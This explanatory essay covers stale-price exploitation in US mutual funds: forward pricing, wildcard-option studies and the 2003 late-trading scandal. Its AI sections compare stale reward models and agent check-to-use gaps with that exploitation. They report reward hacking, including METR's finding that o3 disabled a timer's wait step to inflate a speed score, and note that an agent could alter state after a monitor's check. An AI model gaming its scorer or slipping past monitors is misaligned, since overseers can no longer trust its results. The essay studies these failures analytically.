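# How agents exploit delayed and stale reward signals: lessons from mutual fund timing

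## How an agent gains from a signal that is out of date

A stale signal is a price, score, rating or verdict based on older information than an agent has when it acts. The agent can be any person, firm or computer program whose pay or grade depends on the signal. If the agent knows something the signal does not yet reflect, it can act on the old value and keep the difference when the signal is updated.

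Economists have documented the problem most thoroughly in US mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors. Around 2000, some of these funds sold their shares at prices more than half a day old, and quick traders profited at the expense of the funds' other investors. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence, where the rewards developers use to train a program and the automated monitors they use to check it can both lag behind what the program is doing.

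Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *L* be the lag. The signal at time *t* is *f*(*x*(*t* − *L*)), a function of the older state. The agent knows *x*(*t*), or at least something more recent than *x*(*t* − *L*), but its reward is based on the old signal. It can try to collect the difference between *f*(*x*(*t*)) and *f*(*x*(*t* − *L*)).

### Where a fund's old price comes from

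Investors in an ordinary (open-end) mutual fund buy shares from the fund and sell them back to it at the net asset value (NAV), which is the value of the fund's holdings divided by the number of its shares. Most US funds compute the NAV once a day, when the main US stock exchanges close at 4:00 p.m. Eastern time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires forward pricing, which means that an order gets the next NAV the fund computes after the order arrives, as the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Governing Pricing of Mutual Fund Shares* explains. An order placed at 3:55 p.m. therefore gets the 4:00 price.

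That would be safe if the 4:00 price reflected what the holdings were worth at 4:00. *Predictable Changes in NAV* (Chalmers, Edelen and Kadlec, 2000) reports that funds at the time usually valued each holding at the price of its last trade. For a US fund that owned Asian shares, those trades were at least 13 hours old. Even in the United States, a small company's stock might have last traded at 2:00.

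Old prices are common in finance and mostly harmless, because nobody has to trade at them. A buyer who offers yesterday's price after good news will find no seller. A mutual fund, however, has committed to trade at its NAV with anyone whose order arrives on time. Chalmers and colleagues add that the people who set the price had little reason to get it right, since a fund manager's reputation depends on picking investments and hardly at all on pricing the fund's shares.

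### A worked example

Suppose a fund has 1,000,000 shares and a net asset value (NAV) of $10 a share. News raises the value of its assets to $10.20 a share, but that day's NAV is still $10 because it is calculated from old prices. A trader who has seen the news invests $1 million and receives 100,000 new shares. The next day, the prices used to calculate the NAV reflect the news.

| After the update | If the trader stays out | If the trader buys at $10 |
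|---|---|---|
| Fund's assets | $10,200,000 | $11,200,000 |
| Shares | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Value per share | $10.20 | about $10.18 |
| Original holders' stake | $10,200,000 | about $10,181,820 |
| Trader's money | $1,000,000 | about $1,018,180 |

The trader gains about $18,180 and the original holders lose the same amount, a loss usually called dilution. The SEC's *Investment Company Swing Pricing* (2016) cites a description of this practice, in which a buyer takes advantage of a market upswing by paying a previously established NAV.

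The trader gains less than the full $20,000 (20 cents on each of 100,000 shares) because the trader now owns an eleventh of the fund and so bears an eleventh of the dilution. In general, a trader who buys *n* shares of a fund that already has *N*, at a price too low by *g*, gains *n* × *g* × *N*/(*N* + *n*). Selling on bad news is slightly more profitable. If the assets fall to $9.80 a share and a holder sells 100,000 shares at $10, the holder avoids the full $20,000 loss, and the remaining shareholders bear all of it.

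The loss also shows up in the fund's return. The original assets rose by 2 percent, but the trader's $1 million arrived as cash and did not share in the rise, so the fund as a whole earned about 1.8 percent. Greene and Ciccotello (2006), in *Mutual Fund Dilution from Market Timing Trades*, base their measure of dilution on this effect. They note that the damage on later days depends on how long the extra cash distorts the fund's balance. The table also leaves out trading costs. A fund that has to invest a large sum and then sell to pay it back runs up commissions, which is one reason to think long-term holders lose somewhat more than the trader makes.

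### Three conditions

An agent can profit from a wrong price only if it can predict the coming revision, it can act before the revision happens, and nobody reverses the payment afterwards.

A trader can exploit an old price only if it is wrong and the trader can predict whether it is too high or too low. *On Solutions to the Mutual Fund Timing Problem* (Kadlec, 2004), a study commissioned by the fund industry's trade association, calls a price stale only when relevant information has arrived since the last trade. A 13-hour-old price on a day without news is still roughly right.

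The second condition fails if the agent has to commit before it learns the news, or if the penalty for acting exceeds the gain from the gap. In the example, a 2 percent fee on withdrawals would exceed the profit. Kadlec also discusses pricing each order at the following day's NAV, after most of the predictable movement is over.

The trade is profitable only if the price the trader paid is final. The fund in the example could in principle reprice the purchase at $10.20 the next day and take back the surplus shares. The trader would then gain nothing, however good the forecast.

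### Why the choice of day is worth money

Anyone who can buy a fund at an old NAV holds something very similar to a financial option, which is a right to trade at a set price without any duty to do so. The holder of an option uses it when doing so is profitable and otherwise lets it lapse.

Suppose that each day the NAV is 2 percent too low, 2 percent too high or exactly right, with equal chances. A worker whose pension plan buys shares every payday gains on some days and loses on others, and these average out to zero over time. A trader who looks at the news first buys only on days when the NAV is too low. Leaving aside the trader's own share of the dilution, he gains 2 percent on one day in three and loses nothing on the other two. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the trader's gain but leaves the worker's average at zero. A fund whose NAV is right on average can therefore still lose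 a lot of money to people who choose which days to buy.

Chalmers and colleagues call this the wildcard option, and it closely resembles a financial option. The underlying asset is the fund's portfolio, and the exercise price is the weighted average of the last trades in each holding. The option expires at 4:00 p.m. and is renewed the next day. Anyone with cash has the right to buy, and existing holders can also sell. Many funds allowed only four to six round trips a year, but a trader can save them for the largest gaps. In their test, which allowed about twelve trades a year on days of extreme market moves, each trade in foreign stock funds earned a little over 0.8 percent on average.

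Some traders had an even better option, though it was illegal. The SEC found that brokers had let favored customers place orders before 4:00 and cancel them after the evening's news, so purchases went through only when the news was good.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step the program observes a state (the temperature), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward (one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target). The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. It starts more or less at random, and over many runs, or episodes, training shifts it toward the actions that earned more reward.

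Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the chatbot's policy to score well with it. The judgments don't change after people make them, so a reward model can go out of date much as a fund's NAV does.

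Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. That reward was wrong from the start, so the problem is unrelated to its age. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats going stale and being open to exploitation as two different ways a learned reward can fail. A reward model that no longer matches what people want will produce a worse chatbot, but the policy can gain from the reward model's age as a fund trader does only if the three conditions also hold.

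### Four timing problems

It is easy to lump together several faults that involve time, and they differ in whether the agent has newer information at all.

With a stale signal it does, and that is the entire source of its gain. The fund trader is the standard case.

A delayed signal is correct, but it arrives after the agent has been rewarded or after training has already adjusted the policy. Delay is ordinary in reinforcement learning and does not by itself involve exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes programs learning the video game Pokémon Red, where tens of thousands of actions may pass before a significant reward. Training then has trouble working out which actions deserve the credit, but no one is exploiting the delay. Exploitation becomes possible when the agent is rewarded on a provisional verdict in the meantime. For example, a roofer might collect the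 full fee in August, knowing that the roof will leak in November. The roofer in effect has newer information than the customer, because only the roofer can foresee the final verdict.

The check-to-use gap, which computer security specialists call "time of check to time of use", arises when the state a system has checked changes before the system acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents built on language models, which make a chain of separate calls to tools such as a calendar or a bank account. They judged that 56 of 66 realistic tasks contained a step relying on an earlier reading that could have gone out of date. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the result as acting on "a stale copy". The AI agent is usually in the position of the mutual fund, dealing on old information, and any advantage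 goes to whoever changed the state. Its position is close to the fund trader's only when a monitor does the checking and the agent under supervision can alter things after the check.

The most loosely related case is a timer that measures the wrong interval. A program scored on speed might arrange for the timer to stop before the work is finished, so that the reading is up to date but leaves out part of the work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 switched off the step that makes a timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The model tampered with the timer and had no information that the scorer lacked.

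### Exploitation with and without intent

The fund trader checks the news, predicts which way the NAV will move, and trades on that prediction. A trained policy can behave in much the same way without any such reasoning.

Suppose we change the thermostat example so that the reward depends on a thermometer reading that is ten minutes old, running the heater slightly reduces the reward, and each episode lasts exactly a day. The policy's inputs are the current temperature and the time. Turning the heater off for the last ten minutes saves fuel, and the episode ends before the cooling shows up in any reading. Random variation will sooner or later produce an early switch-off, the reward for that episode will be slightly higher, and training will make the behavior more common. All three conditions hold: the later readings would predictably be lower, the policy acts before they arrive, and nobody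 deducts the reward afterward. This involves no plan to cheat, and the policy need not represent the thermometer's lag.

A policy can exploit an out-of-date signal with less knowledge than a trader needs. Its inputs or actions only have to be related to something the signal does not yet reflect, and the relation has to be regular enough for training to pick up. Although a trader can profit from a surprise that happens once, unplanned exploitation is learned by trial and error, so the same gap has to occur repeatedly.

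Plenty of evidence shows that training reinforces unwanted behavior without intent, although the classic cases involve rewards that were badly chosen rather than old. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by 20 percent on average. Dharna and colleagues write that programs that learned to linger in the early levels of another game, NetHack, "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a more controlled test on a model that was already exploiting its reward in three ways. When the experimenters stopped rewarding two of them without informing the model, its hacking concentrated on the one that was still rewarded.

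Recent language models fall somewhere between the thermostat and the trader. After o3 had produced the plan involving the timer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. These answers are good evidence that o3 could recognize the cheating, which the CoastRunners program could not do, but weaker evidence about its motive. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, and interprets the cheating as a habit from training, where similar behavior was rewarded.

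## Fund prices from 1968 to 2002: one delay removed, another measured

Mutual funds have had two separate problems with old prices. Until 1969, most US funds filled orders at a price they had already computed, so a buyer could compare it with the current market before deciding. The SEC ended that practice, and each order then received a newly computed price, but funds still used some older prices to compute it. Economists began to measure this second delay in the late 1990s.

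### Backward pricing

Under backward pricing, a fund filled each order at the last NAV it had computed instead of the next one. Funds computed a price at 1:00 p.m. and another at 3:30 p.m., on a timetable from rules that the National Association of Securities Dealers, the dealers' own regulatory body, proposed in 1941. The 1:00 price applied from 2:00 to 4:30, and the 3:30 price applied from 4:30 until 2:00 the next trading day. Someone who ordered shares at 1:45 on a Tuesday therefore paid Monday's 3:30 price, which was more than 22 hours old.

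Buyers hardly needed to forecast anything. Freedman (1968), who directed the SEC division that regulated funds, described the results in *Projections, Forward Pricing, and Group Purchasing*. At least one fund's underwriter, the firm that supplied its shares to dealers, would give out the new price before it took effect. Shortly before 2:00, a dealer could know both the current price and the next one, so he ordered at once if the next was higher and waited if it was lower. The SEC's 1968 release called this buying at "the lower of two known prices". Dealers without advance notice could do nearly as well by watching a stock index. In a steadily falling market, a dealer might hold a customer's order for weeks, until the market rose and the price in force was briefly too low.

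Each such purchase diluted the existing holders, as regulators had known for decades. According to Frankel and Cunningham (2006) in *The Mysterious Ways of Mutual Funds*, insiders before 1940 bought fund shares for less than their NAV and redeemed them for more. According to the SEC's 2016 release, funds also sold shares cheaply to attract money and so raise their managers' fees. The Investment Company Act of 1940 gave the SEC power over the timing of fund prices. When the dealers proposed their timetable a year later, the SEC let it stand but said it was not approving it.

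### The rally of April 1, 1968

On Sunday evening, March 31, 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that he would cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and would not run for reelection. On Monday, stocks had their largest one-day rise in about four and a half years. Until 2:00 that afternoon, funds using the old timetable still sold shares at Friday's 3:30 price.

Freedman described a $1 million purchase in a fund that charged no sales commission. The investor bought the shares on Monday at Friday's price and redeemed them at about 4:00 that day at Monday's 3:30 price. Many firms made such round trips easier by using the last calculated price for purchases and the next one for redemptions.

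In *SEC Adoption of Forward Pricing Rule 22c-1*, Cohen (2023) describes how the agency adopted the rule, which he drafted while working there. The staff recommended forward pricing in 1967, but two industry bodies opposed it, conceding that backward pricing diluted holders but arguing that the amounts were insignificant and that forward pricing would be more costly and complicated. After Johnson's speech, investors put large sums into funds at Friday's price and withdrew them over the next few days, so portfolio managers had to invest the money and then sell holdings to repay it. Fund executives complained to the SEC's chairman, who concluded that the industry's opposition had weakened. Cohen relies partly on memory for these events, but Freedman's speech from that October supports his account of the main ones.

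The SEC proposed Rule 22c-1 in June, adopted it in October and put it into effect on January 13, 1969. The agency first wanted two prices a day but settled for one, computed at the close of the New York Stock Exchange, after smaller funds objected to the expense. It also required dealers to stamp each order with the time it arrived, because an order's price now depended on whether it came in before the computation.

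### Why the next price was still old

Forward pricing stopped investors from comparing a known price with a known market, but Rule 22c-1 fixes only the moment of the computation, and not the age of the prices that go into it. If a fund owns *q*ᵢ shares of company *i*, which last traded *L*ᵢ hours before the close, its 4:00 NAV (ignoring cash and debts) is

NAV = Σ *q*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(4:00 − *L*ᵢ) / *N*,

where *p*ᵢ is the company's share price and *N* is the number of fund shares. The single lag of backward pricing had become a separate lag for each holding. *L*ᵢ was close to zero for a large American company, longer for a small one and 13 hours or more for an Asian one, whose price therefore missed the entire US trading day. Since share prices around the world respond to much of the same news, an investor who had watched New York all day had a fair idea of how Tokyo would open.

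The problem grew as US funds bought more foreign shares. Frankel and Cunningham point out that the 4:00 cut-off rested on the assumption that a portfolio's value would change little between the order and the computation. This was reasonable for a fund of large American companies but not for a fund that owned Japanese shares, even if it followed the rule exactly.

### October 1997

The SEC already allowed funds to correct old prices through fair value pricing, which replaces a closing price that no longer seems reliable with an estimate of the asset's current value. Fidelity Investments used fair value pricing for its Hong Kong & China fund in late October 1997, after the Dow Jones index fell 554 points in a day. The Los Angeles Times reported in *How to Price a Mutual Fund?* that the fund posted a 0.2 percent gain on a day when the Hong Kong market fell more than 10 percent. Fidelity had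 based the fund's price on how securities with ties to Hong Kong traded in Britain and the United States after the Hong Kong market closed.

Customers were angry. Some had placed orders overnight and expected a price that reflected the fall, at least 10% lower than the one Fidelity charged them. Any gain from that lower price would have come from the fund's other holders.

The complaints led the SEC to hold special examinations of fund companies that November. American Banker's *SEC Eyes Funds' Fair-Value Pricing of Asian Securities* reported the findings from a speech by Barry Barbash, the agency's director of investment management. Some companies had used fair value pricing for all their Asian shares, some only in certain funds, and some not at all. The rules permitted all three. The companies that stayed with closing prices told the SEC that fair value estimates cost more and require judgment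 that others can second-guess. They also considered the risk of serious dilution too low to justify the expense, much as the industry had in 1968.

In a later example from the SEC's staff, an investor puts $10 million into a $50 million fund that does not use fair value pricing and makes more than $900,000 in two days, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Provides Additional Guidance on Mutual Fund Pricing*. By the formula in the previous section, that profit requires a price about 11 percent too low, roughly the size of the gap in Hong Kong.

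### How much of the next price was predictable

Such days were rare, and on most days a fund's price was only slightly wrong. Chalmers and colleagues also studied these ordinary days. They started with daily returns for 943 funds from February 1998 to March 2000. Dropping funds with fewer than 100 days of data left 484 domestic stock funds, 139 foreign stock funds and 295 bond funds.

They first measured autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's return and the next. Their benchmark was futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, because futures prices respond to news quickly. The futures had an autocorrelation of −5 percent, while domestic stock funds averaged 8 percent and foreign stock funds 18 percent. Stock fund prices therefore reflected some of each day's news a day late. Bond funds, at 11 percent, were close to the 12 percent for Treasury note futures.

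Nobody could trade directly on a fund's own return, because the fund published it after the 4:00 deadline. The main test therefore used only information available in time to place an order:

*R*ᵢ,ₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*F*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ,ₜ

Here *R*ᵢ,ₜ is the return of fund *i* on day *t*, and *F*ₜ₋₁ is the percentage change in S&P 500 futures over the previous day, measured up to 3:55 p.m. *e*ᵢ,ₜ is the part of the return that the futures do not predict. If *b*ᵢ is positive, the fund tends to rise the day after the futures rise.

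The usual summary of the result is R², the share of the variation in the fund's daily return that the previous day's futures explain. It averaged 10.8 percent for foreign stock funds and 0.8 percent for domestic ones. For bond funds, with Treasury note futures as the predictor, it was 1.3 percent.

An R² of 0.8 percent is large enough to matter to a trader, because R² is a share of variance and profit depends on its square root. If a fund's daily return has a standard deviation of *σ*, the predictable part has a standard deviation of *σ*√R². Domestic stock funds had a *σ* of about 1.18 percent, so the predictable part was about 0.1 percent on a typical day. If returns follow a bell curve, the most extreme 5 percent of days have forecasts about 2.3 times that size, and someone who trades only on those days should gain about 0.25 percent each time. The same calculation for foreign stock funds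 gives nearly 0.9 percent.

The measured gains were close to this. Chalmers and colleagues had a simulated investor trade whenever the futures had moved by more than 1.7 percent, a threshold they took from the 30 months before their sample. The average next-day gain was 0.29 percent in domestic stock funds and 0.87 percent in foreign ones, or 0.23 and 0.83 percent after they subtracted the market's own movement that day. They found no reliable gain in bond funds.

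Several details fit the explanation that stale prices were responsible. Adding futures returns from earlier days did not improve the forecasts for stock funds, as one would expect if most stocks trade at least once a day. When the investor watched only the last two hours before 3:55, the gain rose to 0.34 percent in domestic funds and fell to 0.65 percent in foreign funds. This fits because stale U.S. prices were mostly an hour or two old, while Asian prices reflected none of that day's U.S. trading. Domestic small-company funds yielded 0.50 percent a trade, compared with 0.27 percent for large-company funds. In small-company funds that also swung more than the market, the gain was 0.84 percent, about as much as in foreign funds.

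### Using the wildcard option for a year

Chalmers and colleagues simulated a strategy for using the wildcard option in which an investor moves from cash into the fund when the forecast is high and sells when it is low. Each round trip uses the option twice, so six round trips a year give him twelve chances to gain. While he holds the fund, he can offset most of its market risk with futures.

Twelve trades a year at the average gains compound to 2.8 percent in domestic stock funds and 10.4 percent in foreign ones. In the full simulation, an investor who used the option and otherwise stayed invested beat one who held the same domestic funds throughout by 3.2 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. The futures tracked the fund imperfectly on each of the roughly 20 days between trades. The gain per trade is therefore much better established than the gain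 per year, and the strategy always carried some risk.

Fees and trading limits were supposed to deter fund timing. More than half of the stock funds charged a commission to buy or sell, usually 4 or 5 percent, but investors typically paid it only once and could then switch freely among the same company's funds. Of the foreign stock funds without a commission, about a quarter charged a fee on each transaction, and about half limited the number of trades. Customer service staff told the researchers that funds seldom enforced these limits for trades under $1 million. When the researchers repeated their test on domestic funds with no commissions or transaction fees, the gains were almost unchanged.

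Some funds evidently knew about the problem, since those with more predictable returns charged higher transaction fees. Limits on trading showed no such pattern.

### A general test for exploitable signals

The regression can be applied to any signal that is later revised. Let *S*ₜ be the value that determines an agent's reward, *S*ₜ₊₁ the next value, and *z*ₜ something the agent can observe before acting. If *z*ₜ predicts the revision *S*ₜ₊₁ − *S*ₜ, the agent can exploit the signal, unless costs or a later reversal of the reward cancel the gain. If the signal is a price, the predicted revision must also exceed the ordinary return for bearing the risk.

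Two precautions in the fund study apply to any use of the test. The predictor has to be available before the deadline, so Chalmers and colleagues measured it only up to 3:55. The rule for when to act has to come from earlier data, because almost any series contains patterns that look profitable in hindsight.

A negative result is less informative than a positive one because it rules out only the predictors that someone has tried. Bond funds looked safe when the predictor was Treasury note futures, but Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, found that traders could earn 10 to 25 percent a year in certain categories, including funds that held high-yield bonds (those of riskier borrowers) and convertible bonds.

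The test also leaves open why a revision is predictable. Write *x*ₜ for the true value the signal is meant to track, and suppose for simplicity that the next signal is fully up to date. Then

*S*ₜ₊₁ − *S*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *S*ₜ) + (*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ).

The first bracket is the staleness of the signal, and the second is the movement of the true value. An agent who can predict either can profit. Updating the signal removes only the staleness.

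### Estimates of profit and dilution

Several other economists measured the problem before the 2003 case against the hedge fund Canary Capital made it a public scandal. Chalmers and colleagues credit Bhargava, Bose and Dubofsky (1998) with the first study, which covered only five foreign stock funds. Goetzmann, Ivković and Rouwenhorst tried a simple trading rule on 391 international funds in *Day Trading International Mutual Funds* (2001). Greene and Hodges (2002) estimated what the holders lost, and the SEC's *Mutual Fund Redemption Fees* (2005) cited their figures. Zitzewitz estimated both profits and losses.

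| Study | Funds | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava, Bose and Dubofsky | Five foreign stock funds | Trading profit | Large abnormal returns |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | 391 international funds | Trading profit | Large profits from a simple rule |
| Chalmers and colleagues | 139 foreign and 484 domestic stock funds | Profit from 12 trades a year | 10.4% foreign, 2.8% domestic |
| Zitzewitz | International funds | Possible profit in a year | 35–70% |
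| Greene and Hodges | International funds | Holders' loss | 0.48% a year, over $420 million in 26 months |
| Zitzewitz | International funds | Holders' loss | 0.56% in 1998–99, 1.14% in 2001 |

These figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things. A trader's profit is a percentage of the money he trades with, while dilution is a percentage of the whole fund. If timers earned 50 percent a year and the fund lost 1.14 percent, their money would be only about 2.3 percent of the fund. A small group can therefore do very well while each long-term holder loses an amount that is easy to overlook.

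The difference between the two annual profit estimates for foreign funds depends largely on how often the trader acts and how well he forecasts. At 0.83 percent a trade, a return of 35 percent takes about 36 trades a year, three times as many as Chalmers and colleagues allowed, and a return of 70 percent takes about 64. Trading more often means accepting days with smaller price gaps, so a real trader would need even more trades or a better predictor than the S&P 500, possibly futures on the foreign market that trade during US hours.

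The estimates of dilution agree better. Greene and Hodges' 0.48 percent is close to Zitzewitz's figure for 1998–99, which had doubled by 2001. The increase could reflect more money being traded on the gaps, larger gaps, or both. Dollar totals are harder to compare because they depend on how many funds a study covers. A loss of $420 million in 26 months at 0.48 percent a year implies a sample with about $40 billion in assets.

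Dilution estimates also have a clearer meaning for ordinary investors than profit estimates, because dilution is money that long-term holders actually lost. Someone who traded on the right days could have earned a profit of 35 to 70 percent, but that estimate does not establish that anyone did.

### Blume and Keim's dissent

Three years after the scandal broke, Blume and Keim (2006) argued in *Stale or Sticky Stock Prices?* that stale prices explained little of the predictability in US stock funds. They accepted that foreign closing prices were mostly stale, and focused on American shares because trading records showed which of their prices were current.

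They first checked how old the prices were by sorting US stocks from 1993 to 2004 into ten groups by market value and recording when each stock last traded. In the group of largest companies, stocks making up 99.5 percent of the group's value traded within five minutes of the close. The figure was 60.6 percent in the fifth group and 13.3 percent in the group of smallest companies. For the whole market it was 96 percent, because large companies account for most of the value.

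Mutual funds mostly held stock in large companies. At the end of 2004, they had 79.2 percent of their US stock holdings in the largest group and 0.4 percent in the four smallest groups combined. Even self-described small-company funds kept only 7.2 percent in the smaller half of the market.

Blume and Keim then repeated the futures regression on portfolios that contained only stocks with a trade in the last five minutes of the previous day. The predictability barely changed, though it should have disappeared if old prices had caused it. In the second-largest group, for example, a 1 percent rise in the futures predicted a rise of about 0.15 percent the next day, before and after they removed the stale prices.

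They also worked out how much predictability stale prices could possibly produce. Suppose that a fraction *x* of a portfolio's stocks have prices exactly one day old. The portfolio's measured return then combines (1 − *x*) of today's market movement with *x* of yesterday's. Two consecutive measured returns overlap in a single day's movement, which enters one with weight *x* and the other with weight 1 − *x*. In a regression of each day's return on the previous day's, the slope can therefore be no larger than

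*x*(1 − *x*) / [(1 − *x*)² + *x*²].

If 30 percent of prices are stale, the limit is about 0.36. In the fifth group, only 2.3 percent of stocks failed to trade on an average day, which gives a limit of 0.024, but the actual slope was 0.148. In the smallest group, the limit was 0.260 and the actual slope was 0.341, so stale prices could account for much of the effect there.

The changes over time also did not fit the stale-price explanation. In 2001, 99 percent of the US stock funds in their sample tended to follow a good day with another good day. Only 29 percent did in 2002 and 2003, and 81 percent did in 2004. Stale prices can only raise this percentage, and the trading records show no change in staleness large enough to cause such swings.

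Blume and Keim's own explanation was momentum, which they called stickiness, meaning that when the market rises one day it tends to rise the next, even if every price is current. An investor who tried to exploit this directly would have to buy hundreds of stocks and pay a trading cost on each. He could do the same through a mutual fund with one order, often for free. Timers in US funds could therefore profit from the second bracket in the equation above even when the first was close to zero.

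Their case against stale prices is strong for funds of large and medium-sized American companies, but their case for market-wide momentum is weaker. From 1998 on, one day's returns for the largest companies, where funds kept most of their money, barely predicted the next day's. Chalmers and colleagues also found slightly negative autocorrelation in S&P 500 futures. Market-wide momentum should have appeared there first. The data look at least as consistent with news affecting the largest companies' prices first and other companies' prices a day later, even when the smaller companies' shares are trading.

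The two teams also got opposite results on a test that should separate their explanations. If stale prices are the cause, the last two hours of futures trading should predict domestic returns better than the full day does. Chalmers and colleagues found this in actual funds, while Blume and Keim found the opposite in their portfolios, even over the same 26 months. The actual funds may have held some foreign shares, but that would not explain the difference. Foreign prices miss the whole US day, so foreign holdings would favor the full day as a predictor.

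The disagreement is narrower for small companies. When Chalmers and colleagues corrected the stale prices in a simulated small-company fund, the gain per trade fell by about half, so something else may explain the rest. Blume and Keim accepted that stale prices added to predictability among the smallest stocks.

They had no records of what individual timers did, so they inferred from prices that timers in US funds mostly followed momentum. Blume told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that many of the scandal cases involved domestic funds, which gives this view some support but does not show how the traders chose their days. A trader who bought after a late rise in the market would have profited from both stale prices and momentum, without needing to tell them apart. The distinction mattered to the fund because a perfectly current NAV would stop only the profit from stale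 prices.

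## The 2003 trading scandal and why regulators missed it

By 2002, economists had published estimates of how much timers could earn from mutual funds and how much the other holders lost. But the public did not know that many fund companies were selling permission to time their funds until an insider came forward.

### The tip and the complaint

Noreen Harrington was an executive at Stern Asset Management, part of the family business of Edward Stern, who ran Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients). According to Financial Planning's *News Flash Canary Whistleblower Is Masked No More* (2003), she overheard traders boasting about trading mutual funds long after the market had closed, and heard talk of orders placed at 9 p.m. She complained, and resigned in April 2002. According to Money's *Meet the Whistle-Blower* (2004), looking at her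 sister's retirement account later led her to report what she knew.

In late spring 2003 she called the office of Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, without giving her name. In CBS News' *Meet A Major-League Whistleblower*, she said she thought she had witnessed a crime and that Spitzer could act faster than the SEC. His staff doubted the story at first, but they found orders time-stamped long after 4:00.

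On September 3, 2003, Spitzer accused Canary of fraudulent schemes that had earned it tens of millions of dollars since 1999 at the expense of fund investors. Canary settled the same day for $40 million, made up of $30 million in restitution and a $10 million penalty (ThinkAdvisor, 2003). Spitzer also named four fund companies that had made deals with Canary: Bank of America, Janus, Bank One and Strong.

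### Late trading and market timing

Spitzer's complaint covered two practices. One was late trading, in which an investor places an order after 4:00 and still gets the 4:00 price. This restores backward pricing for a few customers and is always illegal.

Late trading was possible because brokers and pension plans collect customers' orders and forward them to the fund in the evening. The SEC allows this as long as the customers decided before 4:00, but the fund receives only the total and cannot see when each customer decided. In a complaint against two San Francisco hedge fund managers, the SEC alleged that their broker, Bear Stearns, gave them direct access to its order software, which passed on orders placed after 4:00 as if they had been placed earlier. The SEC counted about 3,570 late trades between 2000 and 2003, more than 80 percent of the managers' fund trades. It estimated that they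 cost other holders about $49 million, or nearly $14,000 a trade.

A market timer, by contrast, decides before 4:00 and relies on the NAV being calculated from old prices. This is legal in itself, but many funds' prospectuses promised to limit or ban frequent trading. A fund company that secretly exempted one customer was deceiving the rest, and the SEC and Spitzer brought most of their timing cases on that ground.

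Some timers had no deal and hid their identities. The SEC alleged that the two San Francisco managers' accounts at Bear Stearns had numbers beginning with 102, like those of the firm's other hedge fund customers, and that when funds blocked those accounts, the managers asked for "scattered" and "random" replacements and got numbers beginning with 105. The funds saw account numbers but not names, so they could not easily tell that a blocked trader had returned.

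### What the fund companies received

A fund's investors own it, but a separate management company usually runs it and collects a percentage of its assets as a fee. The company therefore earns more when the fund is larger, regardless of who invests in it.

*The Economics of the Mutual Fund Trading Scandal*, by the Federal Reserve economist McCabe (2009), describes the usual terms between timers and fund companies. The timer agreed to leave money, known as "sticky assets", in another of the company's funds, where it earned the company steady fees. In return, the timer could trade up to a set amount in and out of a vulnerable fund. This limit, called "timing capacity", was often five or ten times the sticky assets. Some companies also waived the fees they charged other customers for quick withdrawals, or gave timers unpublished lists of the fund's holdings.

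Houge and Wellman (2005), in *Fallout from the Mutual Fund Trading Scandal*, summarize Spitzer's allegations that Bank of America let Canary trade late in the bank's Nations funds, installed its order system in Canary's offices and lent Canary money for the trades. In exchange, Canary put several million dollars into Nations bond funds.

Such deals were not hard to get. James Nesfield, who looked for timing capacity for Stern, told CBS News that about 70 percent of his calls succeeded. That fall, the SEC surveyed the 80 or so largest fund companies and estimated that half had undisclosed timing arrangements with some customers. At a few companies, including Putnam, portfolio managers timed their own funds.

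### A test for late trading

Zitzewitz (2003), in *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?*, looked for late trading without seeing anyone's order records. An investor who decides before the 4:00 p.m. deadline cannot know how the market will move that evening. If more money enters funds on days when the market rises between 4:00 and 9:00, some investors are probably deciding after the deadline.

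He estimated

*F*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*M*ₜ + *b*₂*A*ₜ + *b*₃*E*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *F*ₜ is the net flow of money into the funds on day *t*, as a share of their assets the day before. The other variables are changes in S&P 500 futures: *M*ₜ from 3:00 to 11:30 a.m., *A*ₜ from then until 4:00 p.m., and *E*ₜ from 4:15 to 9:00 p.m. Ordinary timing makes *b*₁ and *b*₂ positive, and late trading makes *b*₃ positive. He chose 9:00 because it was the latest hour in the Canary complaint.

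The data covered about three quarters of general stock funds, which held 48 percent of the assets, from 1998 to 2003. For international funds, weighted by size, a 1 percent rise in the futures after 4:15 was associated with an inflow of 0.17 percent of assets (*b*₃ = 0.17). The relation was clear until 6:00, weaker from then until 9:00, and absent after that.

On a typical evening the futures moved by about a third of a percent, which brought in or took out about 0.06 percent of assets at a price that was wrong by about 0.26 percent. Multiplying the last two percentages and adding up 250 trading days gives a loss to holders of a little under 0.04 percent a year. Zitzewitz's full calculation gave 3.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for international funds and 0.9 for US stock funds. If the rest of the industry was similar, holders lost about $400 million a year.

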